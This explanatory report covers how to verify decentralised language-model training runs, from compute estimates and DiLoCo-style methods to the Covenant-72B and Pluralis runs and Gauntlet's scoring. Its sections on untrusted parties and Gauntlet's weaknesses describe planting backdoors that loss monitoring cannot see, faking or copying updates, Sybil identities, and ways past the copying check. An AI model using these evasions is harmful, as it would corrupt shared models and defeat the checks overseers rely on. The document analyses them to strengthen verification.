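# Verifying AI training runs shared among untrusted participants

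## What must be verified, and who is not trusted

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the long computation that sets them. Usually one company trains a model in one data centre, on hardware it controls. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, date the rise of another approach to about the beginning of 2024, when startups began using ordinary internet connections to pool processors owned by many people on several continents. Some of these projects are permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can join without approval or identification, so participants may know nothing about one another.

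Verifying a shared training run means establishing facts about it without relying on any participant's word. People who use the model may want to know what data it was trained on, and participants who expect payment may want proof that the others worked too. A government may want to know how large the run was and whether the model is safe.

### One step of training

Training text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a training step begins with a batch of them. In the forward pass the computer runs the batch through the model's layers, one after another, and obtains at each position a probability for every possible next token. It compares these predictions with the tokens that really follow and condenses the errors into one number, the loss. In the backward pass it works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would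 change if that weight changed a little. An optimiser then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

w_new = w_old − η · g

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the shift. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took 18,000 such steps to train a version of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on batches of 491,520 tokens. They saved a copy of the weights, a checkpoint, after every thousandth step.

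Anyone who has the starting weights, the batch, the settings and suitable hardware can repeat a step and should get nearly the same result. Choi and colleagues point out that hardware noise keeps two runs from ending in exactly the same weights.

The arithmetic is easy to count. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass costs about twice as much, since it needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains. That makes six operations per weight per token, and for a whole run

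C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe an internet run with 8.6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens; the formula puts it at about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out a part of the cost that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, and that part stays small as long as the model's internal width is well above a twelfth of that length.

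The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula and also a hardware-based count: number of chips × running time × peak speed × average utilisation. For example, 370,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The two counts rest on different evidence, so an outsider who has the figures for both can check one against the other.

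The formula C = 6ND fits training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text, a program scores it, and then the weights change. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward to backward passes there as high as 1000 to 1, so counting only the tokens that led to weight updates could miss most of the compute. Two models with the same total compute, however it is counted, may also differ a good deal in what they can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that compute used to train a model to reason has added far more ability per FLOP than compute used in the initial training.

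### Two ways of splitting the work

In data parallelism, every participant holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from a different share of the data. The participants then average their gradients so that all copies stay the same. Doing this at every step is very slow over the internet. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a batch that takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange that takes 60, which leaves the processors idle about 94 per cent of the time. Newer methods let each participant take many steps alone and then send only the pseudo-gradient, the difference between the shared weights and the participant's own. With 500 steps between exchanges, the processors in the same example are busy 97 per cent of the time. However, this makes the work harder to check, because each message summarizes about half an hour of computing that nobody else observed.

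Pipeline parallelism is used when a model is too large for one participant's machine. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the next stage as a block of numbers called activations. Each stage then passes gradients back to the one before it. The run that Avraham and colleagues describe combined both kinds of parallelism, with seven stages and many interchangeable machines at each.

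In data parallelism, all messages propose changes to the same weights, so a checker can compare them and discount outliers, or apply an update to a copy of the model and see whether the loss falls. When the layers are split among participants instead, a participant who holds a seventh of them can do neither. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) adds that corrupt activations from an early stage distort the output of every later stage, so an honest participant downstream can appear to be at fault.

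### Who coordinates, and who sees what

Kryś and colleagues ask policymakers to distinguish two terms that are often confused. They define distributed training as training across several distant sites coordinated by one central entity, and decentralised training as training on computing provided by a community, without any central coordinator. No system yet meets the second definition strictly. They concede that no protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, and a year later the permissionless system of Avraham and colleagues still had a single gatekeeper, the Authorizer, which checks each newcomer's software and assigns it to a stage. It is more practical to call training decentralised whenever many independent parties contribute the computing, and then to ask how much central coordination remains. Admission rules also vary. *Covenant-72B* (2026) contrasts its own open run with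 earlier internet runs, which accepted only contributors from an approved list.

In federated learning, the participants, often hospitals or laboratories, keep their data local and share only model updates. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a deployment across three laboratories that exchange only model weights.

| | Who supplies the computing | Who coordinates | Who sees the data | Who holds the whole model |
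|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | One organisation, at several sites | That organisation | That organisation | That organisation |
| Decentralised | Many independent parties | A protocol, in practice with an operator's services around it | Often everyone, since the text is public | Every participant under data parallelism; no ordinary participant under pipeline parallelism |
| Federated | The owners of the data | Usually a central server | Each owner sees only its own | Usually every participant |

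Federated learning is meant to keep data private, but this makes verification harder because only a dataset's owner can inspect it. The privacy is also incomplete. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that the updates can still leak information about local data, and that adding random noise to mask this information may badly degrade a model with billions of parameters.

### Four claims an outsider may want checked

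In Choi and colleagues' terms, the prover makes a claim about a training run and the verifier checks it. The prover may claim that the run used a certain amount of compute, that the participants carried out the agreed training steps, that they used the agreed data and no other, or that the final model passes stated tests.

Suppose some universities and volunteers agree to train a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of medical text, and promise that it will refuse to explain how to make nerve agents. By the formula, this takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Chip records could confirm that figure exactly even if half the machines were training somebody's private model. Every machine could apply the agreed update rule to every batch even though one participant had replaced some of the medical papers with stolen patient records. The data could be exactly as agreed and the model could still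 explain how to make nerve agents, because the medical text included toxicology textbooks. A model trained quite differently could also learn to refuse, so a refusal is little evidence that the rest of the agreement was kept.

Proposals for verifying compliance with international AI agreements make similar distinctions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats rules on large-scale compute separately from rules on models, data and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of model evaluations as a separate verification problem.

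The hardest part of the claim about data to verify is that the prover used no other data. To check whether the prover skipped declared documents, a verifier can pick a few from the list and test whether the model fits them unusually well, as models briefly do with text they have just trained on. The verifier has no list of undeclared documents to pick from. In experiments with GPT-2, Choi and colleagues found that this memorisation test did not detect added data at all. Retraining the affected part of the run did reveal it, but a modest addition confined to a few parts would still go undetected. A prover can also do the forbidden training beforehand. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer who trains first on a private collection and then on the agreed data, in which case all the later steps would be genuine.

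A good check must accept an honest prover with high probability, reject a dishonest one with high probability, and require little computation. Repeating the whole run from a training transcript (the record of data order, settings, random seeds and checkpoints) would meet the first two conditions fairly well, apart from hardware noise. But according to Choi and colleagues, a government that checked every run this way would have to spend as much on computing as all developers together. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) raises the same objection and adds that provers would be unlikely to hand over their data and weights. Methods that need less computation check only samples, so they will almost always miss a lie about a handful of documents.

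### Hashes and commitments

Many of the methods that need less computation depend on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, a change of one bit produces an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A prover can therefore publish the hash of a dataset or a checkpoint, called a commitment, and reveal the file later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed. A tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree, lets the prover reveal one document and keep the rest private.

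Choi and colleagues use hashes to stop a prover from inventing a training history after the fact. The prover hashes every document, joins the hashes with a freely chosen number, and hashes the result to produce a random seed. This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the prover later changes a single character in the dataset, the seed changes, which gives a completely different data order that no longer matches the saved checkpoints. The method requires the dataset to exist before training starts, so it does not work for reinforcement learning.

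*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that commits to the whole course of a training run by recording every update. Each record contains short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the batch, and is tied to the previous record so that nobody can remove or replace one without detection. The system then replays a random sample of the updates. On a model of about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long as without the system. The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or tamper with a scrambled program that signs the records on the trainer's own machine. This is a strong assumption to make about a trainer the scheme treats as hostile.

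A commitment fixes what the prover claimed but doesn't show that the claim is true. For example, a prover can commit to one dataset and mix in another during training. The verifier therefore also needs something that connects the commitment to the training, such as a replay or a proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to data and weights, proves cryptographically that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions. Hashes also can't show how close two sets of weights are. If an honest replay differs from the recorded weights only in the last decimal place, the two hashes will still be unrelated, so the verifier has to compare the weights themselves.

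### The untrusted parties and their motives

An idle participant wants payment, or the finished model, without doing the training. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists several ways to fake an update: return the model just received, return it with a little noise added, or present the difference between the last two shared models as a new gradient. *DICE* (2026), a design for federated training with rewards, adds another method, copying an honest participant's update. A quality test will not expose the copy, because it is as good as the original. Requiring each participant to publish a commitment to its update before seeing the others' would prevent copying, but it would not stop a participant from committing to noise.

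The saboteur wants the run to fail, perhaps to hurt a competitor. Dolatabadi and colleagues simulate several such attacks, including sending constant or random values in place of real activations, flipping signs, and resending old results. Their detector compares each participant's output with a running average for its stage. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught damaging attacks more reliably than weak ones, which is a reasonable trade-off if the aim is to keep training on course.

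Monitoring the loss is a poor defence against a participant who plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. This attacker wants the model to succeed so that other people will deploy it, and therefore has good reason not to disturb the loss. Choi and colleagues say their methods cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Any participant may also join under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. This is a problem for defences that rely on an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, assume that fewer than half the participants at each stage are malicious.

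They also assume an honest coordinator. It runs the nodes that do the checking, sees all the traffic between stages, and supplies the trusted machines for the opening phase. *DICE* similarly assumes that whoever commissions a model has no incentive to cheat, because cheating would spoil the model. That is plausible where the model's quality is concerned, but a coordinator that wants an excellent model may still overstate its training to impress customers, conceal copyrighted data, or report too little compute to stay below a legal threshold. The coordinator's checks on participants do not address any of these.

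The regulator is not part of the run, may not know who took part, and receives whatever evidence the participants choose to produce. Even the validators, the nodes that check or score participants' work, may collude with those they check, a possibility *DICE* allows for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that oversight that depends on seeing large clusters weakens as training spreads out, and that a peer-to-peer run has no single point at which a regulator could intervene. Participants may also distrust the verifier. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who may see the data and weights and will keep them secret, but participants in a run that crosses several borders may not agree on anyone they trust to do so.

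## How open training runs work and how large they are

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, two of the largest models trained over the internet, rely on variants of DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method for training one model on several clusters with poor connections between them. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng et al., 2023) adapts federated averaging to language models. In federated averaging, the standard procedure of federated learning, participants train alone for a while and then average their results.

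### One round of training

At the start of round t every participant holds the same weights, θ(t−1). Participant r trains on its own share of the data for H steps and arrives at different weights, θ_r(t). It then computes its pseudo-gradient:

Δ_r(t) = θ(t−1) − θ_r(t)

The participants exchange these and average them over all R participants:

Δ(t) = (1/R) Σ_r Δ_r(t)

DiLoCo then adds momentum, a fading sum of the averages from earlier rounds, so that a direction in which many rounds agree counts for more:

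m(t) = β m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α (Δ(t) + β m(t))

Here β, a number below 1, sets how quickly the influence of old rounds fades, and α is the learning rate of this shared step. Every participant starts the next round from θ(t).

Douillard and colleagues tried this with eight participants, 500 local steps per round and a model of 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism, with the same amount of data and an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Lengthening the rounds from 50 to 1,000 local steps raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. The largest model tested had 400 million parameters, so it remained unclear whether the method would work for models a hundred times that size.

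DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each message is still as large as the model. At 32 bits per number, a pseudo-gradient for 72 billion weights takes up 288 GB. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced a variant called SparseLoCo that sends only the largest entries, rounds them coarsely, and saves the rest for later:

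a_r(t) = β e_r(t−1) + Δ_r(t)

s_r(t) = Q(Top-k(a_r(t)))

e_r(t) = a_r(t) − s_r(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α (1/R) Σ_r s_r(t)

The buffer e_r holds what participant r has not yet sent. Each round, the participant scales the buffer down slightly and adds the new pseudo-gradient. Top-k keeps the k entries largest in magnitude, Q rounds them to a few bits, and the participant sends the result, s_r. The remainder goes back into the buffer, which is called error feedback.

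A small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. For example, suppose a model has three weights, with k = 1 and β = 0.95, ignoring rounding. If the first pseudo-gradient is (0.9, 0.2, −0.1), the participant sends 0.9 and keeps (0, 0.2, −0.1). If the next is (0.1, 0.2, 0), the participant multiplies the kept values by 0.95 and adds them to it, which gives (0.1, 0.39, −0.095). It then sends 0.39 for the second weight.

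Surprisingly, SparseLoCo sent less data than DiLoCo and produced a better model. Sarfi and colleagues trained 512-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens with eight participants. DiLoCo sent 512 MB per exchange and ended with a loss of 2.76. SparseLoCo sent 17 MB and ended at 2.70, almost matching training that exchanged full gradients at every step (2.69). Sarfi and colleagues think the buffer serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum. Without momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.87, but it returned to 2.76 when each participant kept its own momentum and deleted its largest entries after every exchange, much as error feedback does. SparseLoCo therefore uses no shared momentum. Compressing further, to 5 MB per exchange, raised the loss to 2.79.

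In Covenant-72B, participants took 30 local steps per round, divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 entries from each. Each entry needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed at full precision. This shrinks the message by a factor of 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB. According to *Covenant-72B*, each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

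These design choices affect what a verifier can check. A message in Covenant-72B covers about 12 million tokens and also contains leftovers from earlier rounds. Recomputing it therefore requires the data, the starting weights and the participant's buffer, which never leaves the participant's machine. But the messages are small enough for every participant to download everyone else's. INTELLECT-1 averaged its much larger messages in a ring, where each machine adds its own numbers to a partial sum and passes it on, so no machine ever receives another's complete update. With SparseLoCo, each participant's message is a separate file, which a validator can examine.

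### The main runs

The early runs admitted only approved participants. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained on 1 trillion tokens. Thirty companies and individuals lent computers, and at most 14 machines (112 Nvidia H100 processors) across three continents were active at once. The machines trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 1 to 7 minutes averaging their results.

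Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the company Nous Research, was trained with an optimiser that communicates at every step but heavily compresses what it sends. The run also had an approved list of participants. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as a test of whether internet training works at this size, and announces a move to other models. It says that programs on the Solana blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, coordinate the company's later runs "with no human intermediary". Such a program can enforce an approved list, but somebody still has to decide who is on it.

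Prime Intellect opened its next run to anyone, but only for part of the work. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the run used reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model at mathematics and coding. Outside participants generated and scored the rollouts, which are the model's attempts at problems. Trusted validators checked a sample of these with a fingerprinting method called TOPLOC, and Prime Intellect's own cluster made every change to the weights. A dishonest participant could therefore influence the model only through the answers it submitted and the rewards it reported for them. This division suits reinforcement learning because generating text took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the weights. More than 800 nodes contributed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*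 (2025).

In March 2026, the company Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B, a model whose weights strangers could change during training. It had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with a server that had at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could join, a requirement that excludes nearly all private individuals. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and a scoring system called Gauntlet selected 16.9 of those updates, with a maximum of 20 per round. At least 70 identifiers contributed over the run. *Covenant-72B* treats 70 as a lower bound on the number of participants because identifiers can change owners. But one owner can register several identifiers, so the number of independent parties may have been smaller.

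By the formula C = 6ND, the run took

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

which is about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The figure probably leaves out some work. If the 1.1 trillion tokens include only the accepted updates, and the rejected participants trained just as hard, the network as a whole performed up to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A legal definition of training compute would have to say whether discarded work counts.

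Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B, a run in May and June 2026 that used pipeline parallelism and so suited smaller machines. Its 330 contributed nodes were mostly consumer graphics cards, and about 60 were active at any time. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a systems test from September 2026 that trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens.

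| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | Participants | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 30 providers, at most 14 machines at once | Approved only |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | Approved only |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | – | More than 800 nodes | Open for generating text |
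| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 identifiers, 16.9 contributing per round | Open |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 nodes, about 60 at once | Open, after hardware and software checks |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | – | – |

These numbers are uncertain even for a public run. Pluralis gives 531.8 billion tokens for the 8B model on its website, whereas Avraham and colleagues give 500 billion. They also measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth more than the formula predicts. Part of the excess may come from forward passes that the nodes compute twice to save memory.

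Compute is also a poor guide to what these models can do. The Covenant team tested Consilience and INTELLECT-1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, although Consilience had used nearly five times as much compute. Covenant-72B scored 67.1, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

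### What stayed central

In each permissionless run, one organisation chose the data. Covenant AI converted the text to tokens in advance and hosted the tokens for participants to download. Pluralis divided its dataset into 10,080 pieces and assigned them during the run. This helps a verifier because everyone at least agrees on which data participants were supposed to use.

The runs also depended on ordinary cloud services. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through storage hosted by the internet company Cloudflare. In INTELLECT-2, relay servers controlled by Prime Intellect distributed the new weights, 62 GB each time. The team decided against direct transfers between participants because it judged that exposing their internet addresses to one another was too great a security risk. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the services for registering nodes and assigning them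 work were also centralised, and that a failure of either could have stopped the run.

Covenant-72B's validator had more direct power over the model. It scored the updates, decided which ones counted, and announced the selection to the network. Every participant then applied the selected updates, so an error or bias in the validator's scores would have directly affected the weights. The organisers made other decisions by hand. They held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps when fewer participants than expected joined, and lowered the rate of the shared step when the loss stopped improving. After the open run ended, they trained the model offline on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and instructions. This stage strongly influenced how the chat version responds to users, but even a perfect record of the open run would not include it.

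Pluralis had even more control over who could join its run. Its Authorizer checks each new node's memory, bandwidth and connection delay as well as its software. It then issues short-lived credentials, and the operator can expel a node by not renewing them. Over the run, requests to join came from 612 IP addresses, and 208 were admitted. Most refusals were for lack of room.

Pluralis also ran all 24 machines in the first and last stages and four in each of the five middle stages. Only its machines computed the averages. Because it had machines in every stage, Pluralis could have assembled the whole model, though no outside contributor could. The first and last stages accounted for 30 per cent of the run's processing capacity. If the company's other 20 machines were equally fast, it supplied about 56 per cent of the total. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and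 required specific Pluralis nodes". Their later 13B run did without one central component, the machines that passed data from stage to stage.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant-72B also depended on Bittensor, the network that paid its participants. Bittensor is a blockchain with its own currency, TAO, and hosts separate projects called subnets. Covenant AI trained the model on Subnet 3. On 9 April 2026, a month after presenting the model, the company announced that it was leaving Bittensor.

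The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare. Three people jointly approve changes to Bittensor, but Dare said that co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled them and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, shutting down its subnet infrastructure, removing its right to moderate its own community channels, and timing token sales to put pressure on the company. TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours.

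Steeves replied without addressing the accusations, so they remain one side's account of a commercial dispute. He wrote that the episode would produce the first subnets to run "headless", without an owner in charge, and that Bittensor would tie ownership of a subnet to a long-term commitment of tokens. If the accusations are true, one person could cut off the rewards that kept participants in a run, and checking the participants' work would not have detected or prevented this.

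Subnet 3 continued with a very different kind of training, a contest held between June and August 2026 and described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Anyone could take the current best model, train it further in any way they liked, and submit the result. A submission replaced the current best model if it predicted a set of test passages better by a statistically reliable margin, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. The published model has 8.6 billion parameters, despite the "10B" in its name, and a reported MMLU score of 75.3, well above Covenant-72B's.

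The contest checked only that each winning model predicted the test passages better than the one before it. The organisers prescribed no dataset or training procedure, so the number of training tokens is unknown and the compute cannot be estimated from N × D. The model's documentation does not record whether anyone checked the training data for benchmark questions, which makes the high score hard to interpret. It also records no safety training.

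### How large such runs could become

Epoch AI published its survey on 29 December 2025, while Covenant-72B was still in training. It estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier runs grew 5-fold a year. The largest completed decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of its estimate for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

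Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, because gathering enough processors will be hard. It doesn't expect bandwidth to be the obstacle, since most runs so far have used only a few of the known ways to reduce communication, and combining them should allow much larger models. Epoch AI compares training networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, similar to GPT-4's training run. A more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow another 50- to 5,000-fold.

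The top of that range would exceed any frontier run of 2025, so the forecast depends on frontier runs continuing to grow. It also depends on income for participants. Bitcoin miners bought their equipment because mining was profitable, and a training network would need a comparable source of income to attract as much equipment. Companies at the frontier are unlikely to provide it, because they can afford data centres that train more efficiently. Large networks also use compute less efficiently as they grow. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one participant to eight under DiLoCo reduced performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute. If the same trend held up to 10,000 participants, a run would need six times the compute of a centralised one.

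Estimates of how much computing these networks do are uncertain. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The settings Covenant AI later published, with twenty participants each processing 12 million tokens in a 21-minute round, imply about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second by the formula. That is nearly 4,000 times less than a frontier data centre. The higher figure may reflect the machines' peak speed.

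Covenant-72B's final total was 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest runs and only about 1.7 times Consilience's total. Pluralis-8B and Pluralis-13B were much smaller. Growth in 2026 therefore looks slower than 20-fold, although a few runs are weak evidence of a trend. If growth returned to 20-fold a year, the largest runs would go from Covenant-72B's total to 10^25 FLOP in about a year.

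## Scoring each participant's contribution during training

Under data parallelism, a validator can test whether an update lowers the loss. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) presents a training method built around this test. A server ranks the workers' updates by how much each lowers the loss, minus a penalty for the update's size, and averages only the best. It picks the test data after the updates arrive, so workers cannot tailor their updates to that data. In image-recognition experiments with 20 workers, the method kept working when most workers were faulty, whereas methods that compare updates with one another usually need an honest majority.

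Gauntlet, the system that selected updates for Covenant-72B, uses a similar test to decide which participants' updates enter the model and how much each participant earns.

### How Gauntlet computes a score

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define the basic score of participant p as

LossScore_p = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ_p, D)

where L is the loss, θ the shared weights, Δ_p the participant's pseudo-gradient and D a random sample of the training data. A useful update has a positive score. The step size β is smaller than the learning rate of the real update, because one participant's update is noisier than the average of many. With too large a step, even a good update can raise the loss.

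These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a participant that does the same thing every time. The ranking of participants within a round is more stable, so the validator feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill raises a participant's rating when that participant outscores others tested in the same round. Ratings carry over between rounds, so the validator can test a few participants at a time and still compare all of them.

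A high rating does not show that a participant did any work, since updates are public and easy to copy, and one owner could submit the same update under several names. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text for the round. An update usually improves predictions more on the text behind it than on other text. The validator computes the LossScore on both and keeps a running score μ:

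μ_p ← γ μ_p + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore_p on assigned data − LossScore_p on random data)

The sign is +1 or −1, and γ, a number below 1, sets how slowly μ changes. μ tends to stay above zero for a participant that trains on its assigned text, but stays near zero for a copier, because the copied update came from text assigned to someone else.

Cheaper checks cover more participants. The validator checks that an update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the participant's weights, two from each block of the model, with its own. In Gauntlet's first large run, participants applied only the sign of the averaged update, so every weight moved by exactly the learning rate α in each round. With N weights compared, the formula

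SyncScore = (1/αN) Σ |θ_validator − θ_participant|

therefore gives a rough count of how many rounds the participant's copy is behind. A score above 3, or any other failed check, multiplies μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row reduce it to less than a third. Participants report these weights themselves, which makes the check better at catching accidents than lies.

The final score is μ times the rating. The G participants with the highest scores each get a weight of 1/G in the shared update, and the others get none. To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, squares the results and pays in proportion to them. Squaring is meant to make it more profitable to put ten processors behind one strong participant than to register ten weak ones.

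### One round with invented numbers

Suppose four participants submit updates, the validator averages the best two, and γ is 0.9. All numbers here are illustrative. A and B trained honestly, B on twice as much text as A, while C copied B's update and D sent noise. B's update lowers the shared model's loss on the random text from 2.500 to 2.489, so B's LossScore on random data is 0.011.

| | LossScore, assigned data | LossScore, random data | Old μ | New μ | Rating | Final score | Share of payment |
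|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.60 | 0.640 | 24 | 15.4 | 37% |
| B | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.70 | 0.730 | 28 | 20.4 | 62% |
| C | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.05 | −0.055 | 27 | −1.5 | 0% |
| D | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 15 | 1.5 | 1% |

The validator averages the updates from A and B. C's update performs exactly as well as B's on random text, and can be detected only by comparing that result with its result on C's assigned text. D's noise made the model worse on both samples, but by chance slightly less so on the assigned one. This raised D's μ, so D earned about 1 per cent of the payment despite contributing nothing useful.

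Such luck is hard to remove. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies open contests in which each accepted improvement becomes the new baseline. It proves that if scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back also pays something, on average, for a change that does nothing. In the paper's tests on a small model, a simple check accepted a renamed variable as an improvement 8 times out of 20. Gauntlet isn't such a contest, but its scores are also noisy and its payments are never negative. As a remedy, Zanolini and Le propose charging a fee for every submission.

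### From 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who registered. Each round averaged the updates of 15 participants, but the validators could test only five, so at least ten updates were included based on their senders' earlier results.

The default training program processed about 400,000 tokens per participant per round, and participants were free to change it. The finished model scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the same as a model that the team trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens. The two models were within half a point of each other on two other tests. During the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in the conventional run, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that participants processed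 extra data or tuned their settings. This is plausible because, in their simulations, a participant that processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one that processed 400,000.

Gauntlet could not measure how much data each participant processed, and the team could only estimate a total of 100 to 200 billion tokens. That estimate puts the compute between 7.2 × 10^20 and 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, using the formula C = 6ND. A regulator could not use these scores to tell whether a run had crossed a compute threshold.

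For the 72-billion-parameter run, the Covenant team kept the loss test and the ranking. *Covenant-72B* reports that the checks that need little compute now covered all participants, and that the assigned portions of data could overlap. A copier whose data overlaps with the victim's should be somewhat harder to detect. The validator also filtered out some submissions on suspicion of copying.

The team also changed how it handled oversized updates. In a plain average, one update a thousand times larger than the rest would determine the result. The 1.2-billion run divided each update by its norm, a measure of its size, so that all updates had equal weight. Covenant-72B scales updates relative to the median norm, which also prevents one huge update from dominating. According to Learn Bittensor, a website about the network, somebody disrupted the whole subnet one Christmas Day by sending pseudo-gradients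 with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours on a fix.

### What Gauntlet can miss

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss some kinds of malicious behavior, and that a participant can do harm with a single bad update before the validator lowers its rating. Limiting the size of updates reduces the second risk but does not remove it. A participant could build up a good rating over many rounds and then send a harmful update of normal size, and there is a fair chance that the validator would not test it in that round.

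A backdoor is an example of the first weakness because it doesn't affect the LossScore unless the test text contains the trigger.

A participant could probably pass the copying test by mixing a copied update with a little training of its own, because the test records only whether an update helps more on the assigned text, not by how much. Gauntlet also requires a participant to include the assigned text in its training but does not stop it from adding other text.

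The scoring also depends on the validator. On Bittensor, several validators score the participants, and the network combines their scores to set payments. For simplicity, however, the list of contributors to the 1.2-billion-parameter model came only from the validator with the largest deposit of tokens. Participants store their updates as timestamped files, so anyone who kept those files, the shared weights and the test samples could check that validator's choices by recalculating the LossScores.

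### Pipelines need a different check

Computing a LossScore requires the whole model, but each machine in a pipeline holds only part of it. A validator could collect the weights of every stage and assemble a model, but an attack might already have damaged training by then. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks do so within a few steps, and occasional spot checks can miss them. Having a second machine repeat all the work would catch every attack they considered, but it would halve the network's throughput.

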